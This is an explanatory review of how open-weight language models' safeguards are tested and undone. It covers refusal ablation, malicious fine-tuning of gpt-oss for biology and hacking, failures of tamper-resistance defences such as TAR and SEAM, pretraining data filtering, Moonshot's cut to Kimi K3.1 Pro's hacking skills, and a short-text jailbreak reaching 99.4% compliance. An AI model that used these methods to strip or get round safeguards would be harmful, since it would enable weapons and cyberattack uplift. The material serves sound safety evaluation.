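The accuracy score includes lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that guesses at random should get about a quarter of them right, so if it never refused, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25. A standard correction subtracts the score expected from guessing and rescales the rest. For the 405B Llama this gives (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80, and for the 1B model about 0.43. The largest model's corrected score is nearly twice the smallest's, while its raw score is only about 1.5 times as high.

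Multiplying also assumes that a model is equally accurate on the questions it answers and the ones it refuses. Suppose the two figures for the fine-tuned 405B model applied to the same questions. If it could answer 85% correctly but refused 20%, it would give correct answers to between 65% and 80% of them. The product, 68%, is near the bottom of that range. Before tampering, the same model would give correct answers to at most 3%. The gap would therefore be between 0.62 and 0.80 however accuracy and refusal were related, so the assumption matters little for large models. It matters more for the fine-tuned 1B model, which could give correct answers to anywhere from 15% to 57% of the questions.

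A more serious problem is that the two figures come from different sets of questions. Picking the right option on a harmless question is much easier than writing correct instructions for a dangerous task, and following such instructions in a laboratory is harder still. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The measure could also be too low for a well-funded attacker, who might use training to add to the model's knowledge as well as to reduce its refusals.

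Training a model to comply can also make its answers worse. The FAR.AI team asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the answers. Fine-tuning on harmful examples cut the 8B Llama's score from 0.93 to 0.70, but its WMDP accuracy stayed at 0.73, so the damage did not show up in the multiple-choice test. The 405B model's score fell less, from 0.97 to 0.92, and refusal ablation caused almost no loss.

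The damage can be much worse than that. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the tampering settings that made models most harmful according to an automatic grader. When they ignored side effects, Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to nearly everything but is probably little use to a criminal, so they counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original knowledge score.

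Even with this restriction, all 21 tested models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters, could reach a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. In separate, smaller tests of bigger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, so greater size did not prevent this. The score is higher for answers that are compliant, specific and convincing, which makes it more informative than a count of refusals, but a convincing answer about chemistry may still be wrong.

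### Refusal rates for newer models

Developers still publish refusal rates as evidence of safety. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. A hospital or school that downloads Beam can use those figures to judge how it will behave as released, but not how it would behave after someone had removed its refusals.

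Refusal rates can mislead even about unaltered models. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Its director, Adam Hadley, reported the results in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal. The models fully refused 57% of the time, but in another 15% of cases they warned the user and then supplied the content. When the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Each test was a single question with no second attempt, so a persistent user would probably get more help.

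In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) asked leading models about biological research with possible harmful uses, and nine of 18 showed the same habit of hedging and then helping. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the full set of 19 models. Grok 4.20 best separated risky requests from harmless ones but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. A model can reach a high refusal rate by turning away legitimate scientists, which does nothing to stop someone who has a copy of another model with its refusals removed.

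A closed model's refusals may come from the provider's filter rather than the model, which further complicates comparisons with open models. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biology tasks, the filter accounted for more refusals than the model did in most of the configurations tested. The filter is part of the hosted service, so it would not stop anyone who ran the weights privately.

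Tech Against Terrorism's pilot included two models whose refusals other people had already removed, both free to download from mainstream sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The published rates don't measure how much ability the two models lost when their refusals were removed, and CTC Sentinel notes that such models can perform measurably worse than the originals.

Evidence is thinner for the largest releases. Researchers have removed refusals from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. British and American government institutes jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3, but they tested the version hosted by its developer, Moonshot AI. Even in that version, the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop software exploits. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, 2026, and Hadley wrote that month that nobody outside the company could say how the model would behave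 once someone started removing its safeguards.

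## How much dangerous ability can a well-funded attacker add?

An attacker with money and skill could remove a model's refusals, then also train it in a dangerous field and give it better tools. The most direct way to learn how much dangerous ability this adds is for the developer to try it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and objected that earlier estimates of harm from open-weight models relied on the released version's refusal rates.

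### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined a team with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and at least $1 million to spend on computing. They assumed the team could not train a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch. That condition matters because a group that could would gain little from the release.

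OpenAI's researchers took the role of the attacker, using the company's most effective reinforcement-learning methods. They tried two kinds of malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release.

One kind of fine-tuning cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering its score on a difficult science test. A careful attacker can therefore avoid the loss of general knowledge that Hossain and colleagues found after cruder tampering.

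The other kind added training in a particular field. The model practiced specialist biology tasks with a web browser and hacking puzzles with a command-line terminal. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also tracks a model's ability to speed up AI research. The researchers left out that ability because they judged gpt-oss far from the danger level and thought a little more training was unlikely to change this.

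The researchers compared the results with those of one closed model, OpenAI's o3, and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. They did not fine-tune any of the open-weight models, but they did test a Perplexity research product, apparently built on R1, to see what an open-weight model could do with a browser.

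### Results in biology

The team ran four main tests. Three contain harmless questions that stand in for steps where an attacker would probably get stuck, and the fourth contains explicit questions about biological weapons.

| Test | Task | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things specialists know but rarely write down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
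| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a laboratory protocol | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in an experiment | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After the malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. It stayed below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had prepared training data to address that weakness.

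TroubleshootingBench was a new test based on procedures that scientists with doctorates had used in the laboratory and wrote out themselves. The procedures were not available online, so a model could not have memorized the answers or looked them up. This was the only main test on which gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models, and the unmodified version beat them too.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. A much poorer attacker can get a good part of that improvement, because removing refusals is cheap and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it. The expensive part of the attack seems to have added less. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not raise scores further.

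SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. These tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out too late.

### Results in cybersecurity

There were two kinds of cyber tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to explore a simulated network and link several steps into a complete attack.

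Training on easier challenges raised the score on professional ones slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the professional challenges. On the five cyber ranges, four of which the team classed as easy, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless they received hints. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, but they expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

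The researchers give several reasons for the small gain. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little, because even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something helpful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on those skills before release. The researchers also tried other kinds of training and ways of choosing the best of several answers, but none added more than four percentage points.

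Persistence is another way to improve a weak attacker's results. The researchers estimated how often a model would solve a challenge at least once in k attempts with this formula:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is 1 if attempts are independent and lower if they tend to fail in the same way. Suppose p is 20%. If attempts are independent, seven are enough for a more than 75% chance of at least one success. With an α of 0.31, it takes about 367, because the model keeps making the same mistakes.

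The researchers fitted a curve to their data and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to score 75%. They call the method naive, and it extrapolates from a modest score to a high one, so the exact figure means little. How much it matters that an attacker needs hundreds of attempts depends on the crime. Someone searching public source code for flaws can try as often as their computing budget allows, while an intruder in a live network risks discovery with each attempt.

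### From test scores to "small marginal risk"

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk because the fine-tuned model was generally no better than o3, which was itself below High, and not far ahead of open-weight models that anyone could already download. The abstract of the conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* makes a stronger claim, describing the "net new harm" as limited, but the study measured usable ability rather than harm. OpenAI ran most of the tests, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

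OpenAI put a lot of work into improving gpt-oss but did no malicious fine-tuning on rival open-weight models, which makes the marginal risk look too large. If the same work had added five points to DeepSeek R1's score, gpt-oss's lead on SecureBio's tests would have disappeared. The case for a small marginal risk is therefore strong where an untuned rival already matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It is weaker on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss led before any extra training. Leaving the rivals untuned also makes the absolute risk look too small, because OpenAI did not measure what an attacker could do with the best rival after fine-tuning.

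Using o3 without refusals probably biases the other comparison in the opposite direction. A criminal with a jailbreak will usually get less from a closed model than an OpenAI researcher gets from a version that never refuses. Gpt-oss would therefore look more useful to criminals if the study compared it with what they could actually get from o3.

OpenAI's tests may understate the absolute ability of a tampered gpt-oss, because its own effort was limited in several ways. The training data were fairly small and had gaps, with many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were basic, although other researchers had obtained better results from systems that divide a task among several agents. More pretraining on specialist documents might also add knowledge that reinforcement learning does not. However, gpt-oss did about as well in biology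 as a similar OpenAI model with less filtered data, which suggests the gain could be modest. The effect of these limits on the estimate of marginal risk is harder to predict, since better data, tools and pretraining would help rival models too.

Proxy tests can overstate or understate the danger. Good written answers may exaggerate what an attacker could achieve in a laboratory. But a model could also help with a step that nobody tested, or be easier to run and fine-tune than other models, and the scores would reflect neither. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

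Random error has no consistent direction, but it limits what can be concluded from a score of zero. Suppose the five cyber ranges were a random sample of similar tasks, with one attempt at each. A model that could solve 45% of all such tasks would still fail all five about one time in 20. The zero therefore shows that gpt-oss was not reliable at simple network attacks, not that it was incapable of them.

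Estimates made at release also increasingly understate what an attacker could do, because the weights stay available while training methods improve. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, shows how much additional training can add. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training (training after pretraining). GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym within six hours, and GLM-5.3 solved 130. The score on ExploitBench, another exploitation test, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

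The model card calls this cyber ability "emergent" and says that it developed faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. OpenAI tried broadly the same approach on gpt-oss, with little success. Z.ai is a full-scale developer and may have spent far more than the attacker in OpenAI's study, so the two cases are not equivalent. Still, the GLM result makes it unsafe to assume that a finished model has little cyber ability left to gain.

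### Why a worst-case test is not a ceiling

Let C be the highest score that an attacker with a given budget could get from a model. An evaluator tries n attacks and records the scores s₁ to sₙ. Apart from random error,

max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≤ C

A better attack can raise the left side closer to C. No number of failed attacks proves that C is low, because the next one might work. C also rises as the attacker's budget grows and methods improve.

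In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's known original ability tampering could recover after attempts to remove it. They took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that scored 0.70 on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and used eight methods to make it "unlearn" the subject. They saved versions at different stages and added one from another team, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

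One of the unlearning methods lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.26, about what random guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 0.28, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. Across all the models, the better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack in 64 of 65 cases.

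Tampering tests are also useful for closed models. Evaluators cannot try every prompt, so they can treat the result of fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what some undiscovered prompt might achieve. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building to hold several times the load it should ever carry.

Even in this experiment, fine-tuning did not always find the worst case. The UK AI Security Institute supplied prompt attacks that most of the research team could not see, and these beat fine-tuning on 5 of the 65 models. On the original Llama, before any unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack reached 0.71.

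The experiment applies only partly to a case like gpt-oss, because all the models in it came from one small Llama model and the attacks mostly recovered knowledge that the original already had. Che and colleagues could compare their results with the original model's score of 0.70, but nobody has such a reference point for the ability an attacker might add to a new model.

Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests provide "tighter upper bounds" on what someone could extract from a model. That is true only in a practical sense, and only if the evaluator at least matches the attacker in every way that matters, including data, skill, methods and computing power. OpenAI could reasonably make that claim about most criminal groups in August 2025, but not about a major government laboratory or an attacker using the methods of 2027. A careful report of a worst-case test would therefore state the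 date and the attacker's assumed budget.

It would also help if evaluators reported how the score changed as they spent more. If each extra month of work still adds several points, the true limit is probably well above the last score. The result is more reassuring if several different methods stop helping at about the same level. Wallace and colleagues offer some evidence of such a plateau for cybersecurity, where none of their alternative methods made much difference. But those methods all used basic tools and limited data, so they could all have stopped short of the true limit for the same reason.

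### Tests of later models

Few developers report this kind of test. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organization, and found a tampering evaluation only for gpt-oss. They knew of no other frontier open-weight model with results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them, so the review covers only what they disclosed. Che and colleagues had earlier noticed the same gap in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 reports, which describe attempts to provoke harmful behavior but no tampering.

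Thinking Machines has since reported its own test of Inkling and a smaller version. Before publishing the models, it fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and tested them on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that these versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company doesn't describe any extra training in a dangerous field, so the result covers only the cheaper of OpenAI's two attacks and doesn't show what a well-funded team could add. Its summary also gives no scores, so outsiders can't easily judge how close the comparison was.

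Official advice increasingly favors such tests. UK AISI, the British institute that supplied the private attacks, says full access to a model allows more rigorous estimates of worst-case harm. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, call evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open-weight release.

That framework appeared in November 2026, about three months after GLM-5.3, whose model card reports no tampering test. Z.ai did delay the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and selected security partners evaluated the model first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. The partners may have tried fine-tuning,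 but neither the model card nor the framework mentions it.

Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking than gpt-oss was. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Kimi K3 overtook it on ExploitBench the following month, with 32% against 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.3 then scored 54.4 in Z.ai's own tests in August. The TechInformed article also reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network, the kind of task on which gpt-oss had scored zero without hints. The two studies used different networks, so the results show a large advance but not its exact size.

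The leading closed models were still ahead. Kimi K3 could not make V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, run an attacker's code in any of 41 tasks, while the best comparison models managed it in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain the gap. They block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trained a model to imitate Claude's answers would find few examples of that skill in them. If this is right, an attacker would face the same obstacle in copying the skill from a closed model. Training on tasks that a computer can check, as Z.ai did, doesn't depend on another model's answers.

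An attacker in late 2026 would have little reason to start with gpt-oss. Newer open-weight models begin with more ability and may respond differently to further training, so we can infer almost nothing about their marginal risk from the small one that OpenAI estimated for gpt-oss in 2025. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. A worst-case test of that model would need to measure how much of the missing skill a well-funded team could restore.

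## Can a model be made hard to fine-tune for harm, and how is that tested?

Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material is one of several attempts to build a safeguard that survives release. This quality is usually called tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards by changing its weights. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to increase the effort required.

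The price of an attack matters to a risk estimate because it limits how many people can carry one out. In an invented example, 10,000 people want to misuse a model and can each spend at least $100 on it, but only 500 of them can spend $10,000 and only 20 can spend $1 million. A safeguard that raises the price of tampering from $100 to $10,000 stops 95% of these people from tampering with the model themselves.

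It may not stop them from downloading someone else's work. If each person who can afford the attack has an independent 1% chance of carrying it out and publishing the result, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − 0.99^N

The chance that a tampered copy appears online is more than 99% for 500 people and about 18% for 20 people. In this example, raising the price a hundredfold barely reduces that chance, but raising it ten-thousandfold reduces it a lot. A moderately durable safeguard is therefore more useful against attackers who keep their models private than against people who remove refusals and share the result.

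Developers have tried two main approaches. They can train a finished model to resist tampering, or they can keep hazardous material out of its training data so that an attacker has less to recover.

### Training a finished model to resist tampering

The best-known early method of this kind is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. It rehearses the attack during training. At each round, the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will still prefer to refuse. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

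average over simulated attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λK(θ)

H is high when the attacked copy is more likely to give harmful answers than harmless ones. K is high when the original model has lost ordinary abilities, and λ sets the weight given to K.

SEAM, a 2025 method, is designed to set a model's weights so that fine-tuning it to give better harmful answers tends to make it worse at everything else. An attacker could still remove the refusals but would end up with a less useful model.

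Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best have lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that tests of these defences could mislead, because small changes to the way an attacker fine-tuned the model could defeat defences that had looked durable. Outside researchers also found that TAR made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

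A defence can also hold against fine-tuning and fail against something simpler. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied TAR and SEAM to models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, then tried two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One of them was refusal ablation, the direct edit to the weights that the FAR.AI team had used. On one set of harmful prompts, ablation had the following effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

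| Safeguard | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

TAR did much better than SEAM here, but its advantage is uncertain on HarmBench, another set of prompts. The paper gives TAR's HarmBench rate after ablation as 33% in one place and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same search. The rate was already 29% before the attack, so TAR was not refusing reliably even then.

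A prompt counts as broken in these results if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it, which favors the attacker. But a single variant achieved most of the same effect when it was chosen after a trial on separate prompts. Against SEAM, such a variant got harmful answers to 58% of the prompts in the table's set, compared with 4% for a variant chosen at random.

Kuo and colleagues attribute these failures to the harmful knowledge that the defences leave in place. When they added ablation to the attacks simulated during training, the attacks' success rates fell by 10% to 20%. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of tampering, but they also say that training a finished model may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

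### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it rather than uncover it. To test whether teaching is harder, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They varied how much text related to biological threats they removed from the data.

The filter used one or two stages. The first stage searched each pretraining document for terms from a list associated with the topic. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. In the two-stage version, a small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labeled, judged the rest. This version used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

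The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining total. Many of those documents were harmless, but the researchers saw no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topic, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected only by training after pretraining. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Filtering also protects against accidental weakening, since fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

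The tests measured knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%, far above chance. The 57% scored by the smallest Llama in the FAR.AI study may therefore reflect very little knowledge. To correct for this, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never presented the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it.

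One attack on the models' internal activity worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but failed on the harder version. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models to take multiple-choice tests rather than to understand biology.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

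Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to search for, the model adds little to what a person could find without it. Casper and colleagues reply that experts search better than novices do, and a model with knowledge of the field may likewise search better than one without it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The weakness also has a benefit, since a vaccine researcher can give the filtered model the papers it needs.

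The team also tried training models on deliberately false biology, but this did not improve on filtering. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers think the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

The 10,000-step result is the strongest evidence that a safeguard can last, but it comes from the team that built the safeguard. TAR also looked durable until outsiders attacked it. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so other researchers can try to break filtering too. O'Brien and Casper are also lead authors of the review that describes filtering as promising, so the review does not independently support the experiment.

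### Why filtering has not always worked

In OpenAI's comparison, filtering hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data had no clear benefit. Filtering has also given mixed results in open biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than text. Some developers left out data on dangerous viruses, but fine-tuning later gave the models part of the missing ability.

There are several possible explanations, and no experiment has separated them.

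Casper and colleagues emphasize the breadth of the data removed. Removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to produce a durable gap in the model's knowledge, while removing a narrow topic does not. A model trained on everything around a topic may need only a few examples to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, including a lot of ordinary biology, but the developer of a biological model can't do that without defeating the model's purpose.

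The amount of filtering may also explain the gpt-oss result, but outsiders can't check because developers of large models rarely publish how much data they removed, how they chose it or whether they tested the effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none gave these details.

Another difference is scale. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and their developers stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the public biology test. A larger model learns more from each document and might piece together a missing fact from fragments that no filter would catch. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need much heavier filtering. If they do, the result for a 6.9-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to how well the same filtering would work on a model more than a hundred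 times its size.

The tests differed too. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested what a model could recall, while OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its attack. Filtering could have removed a good deal of knowledge from gpt-oss and still made little difference to the results when the model could look things up. In that case the two findings would be compatible, and OpenAI's would be closer to what an attacker could do.

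Finally, filtering training data works better for some kinds of harm than others. It can keep facts about a pathogen out of a model, but a tendency to be rude or to comply with any request is not a piece of knowledge, and attempts to filter out such tendencies have not lasted. Hacking skills are difficult to filter out because finding a flaw to exploit takes most of the same skills as finding one to repair, so removing those skills would also make the model a worse programmer.

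### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot ran into that problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of Kimi K3 with far more training after pretraining. During that training, the company saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily, though Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

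Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
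| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cut | 90.5% |

The extra training added 57 points, and the cut removed fewer than 10 of them, about a sixth. Maier calls the comparison rare and worth having, but more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests.

It may be even more modest. All four scores are exactly what a test of 21 tasks would produce if the models had solved 7, 17, 18 and 19 of them. A larger test could give the same percentages, but only if its number of tasks allowed all four. If there were 21 tasks, the cut reduced the number the model solved by two, a difference that could easily be luck.

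AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Despite the word "absolute", this is an argument about marginal risk, because Moonshot compares the model with closed models that are already available and judges that it remains behind them. The cut in hacking ability moved K3.1 Pro from slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model to slightly behind it, perhaps by one task in each direction.

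Moonshot's cut differs from the *Deep Ignorance* experiment in more than scale. In that experiment, O'Brien and colleagues kept the material out of training from the beginning. Moonshot removed it only from later stages and started from K3, a model that could already solve a third of the tasks, so there is less reason to expect the resulting gap to last.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost points. Two outside teams have examined the model in other ways. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% under a simple attack that reused the same short text. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability on three new simulated networks. Its report,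 *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, although neither completed the hardest network.

The institute's result means that the model is very capable at hacking even with the cut. Moonshot has already shown that the same starting model can reach 90.5% with the right training, so an attacker would know that the missing points can be recovered. But the attacker would have to find suitable tasks and pay to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. For most attackers, that cost is probably a bigger obstacle than the cut, and they would gain little by paying it.

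### Steps, tokens, money and skill

A fine-tuning step is one adjustment of the weights, and the attacker chooses how much text each step uses. A claim that a model resists 10,000 steps therefore doesn't show how much training text it can withstand. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, each step used about 30,000 tokens. An attacker who used ten times as much text per step would get through the same amount of text in 1,000 steps as that experiment would in 10,000.

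The choice of unit can also make two results look further apart than they are. If each step uses ten examples, a defence that survives 300 steps has withstood training on 3,000 examples. Some of the gap between developers' and outsiders' results may therefore come from using different units, but outsiders have defeated the same defences too often for this to explain all of it.

Tokens are a better measure of how much training data an attacker needs. The attack on the filtered models used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining. But in a token count, a page of well-chosen instruction counts the same as a page of loosely related text.

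Money is closest to what a risk estimate needs. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* were longer than that, at about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, this comes to

17 × 2 × $3 = $102

The cost is roughly proportional to model size and the number of tokens, so the same attack on a conventional model ten times as large would cost about $1,000.

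The filtered models withstood this attack, so a successful one would presumably cost more, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. A group with $10,000 could pay for about a hundred times as much training, but it would have trouble finding enough text. The researchers had already gone through their collection twice, and the model would probably learn less from further passes. The cost of attacking a filtered model may therefore depend more on the supply of good data than on computing. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the limited supply of data is.

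The skill needed to tamper with a model has no agreed unit. An expert may succeed on the first attempt where a novice pays for twenty failures, and an estimate of the novice's cost should include those failures. Evaluators could report how many attacks they tried and how many hours they spent on them, but published tools let people use an expert's methods without having the expert's skill. An estimate of the skill needed therefore goes out of date as soon as someone releases a better tool.

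### Measuring the whole attack

Whatever the unit, testing the model only at the end of an attack can give the wrong answer. Harmful fine-tuning can raise a dangerous ability at first and then damage the model so badly that the ability falls again. Consider two invented models that both score 10 on a proxy test before an attack:

| | After 200 steps | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
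| Model A | 60 | 45 | 20 |
| Model B | 15 | 25 | 40 |

An evaluator who tests only after 1,000 steps would call model A safer, but an attacker would stop at step 200 and keep that copy. Tracking the score throughout the run shows the highest score an attacker can reach and how soon. If a score of 40 were enough to be dangerous, model A would become dangerous within 200 steps and model B only after about 1,000.

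A single number for the whole run, such as the average score, makes it easier to compare many defences. Over the three points in the table, model A averages about 42 and model B about 27, which ranks them correctly. But a model that briefly reached 90 and then collapsed could have a low average and still be the most dangerous of the three, so an evaluator should also report the peak.

Averaging the results of several attacks causes the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues tracked their models throughout fine-tuning, but their graphs show the mean of four attacks, two that changed every weight and two that used adapters. The mean is a fair summary of how the defence usually performs, but a worst-case estimate needs the result of the most successful attack.

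## Do models with high scores make people more able to cause harm?

WMDP and the biology tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss score a model working alone. A person who wants to cause harm with a model has to ask it the right questions, notice when it is wrong and carry out its advice. An uplift trial tests the person and the model together.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model. The group without one usually has ordinary internet access. If volunteers chose for themselves, the most capable might all pick the model, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of skill. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and larger groups match more closely.

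Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the volunteers do harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. The researchers also choose one main result, the primary outcome, and register it before they see any data. Otherwise, they could measure 20 outcomes and report whichever looked best. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 outcomes will look significant by chance even if the model has no effect on any of them.

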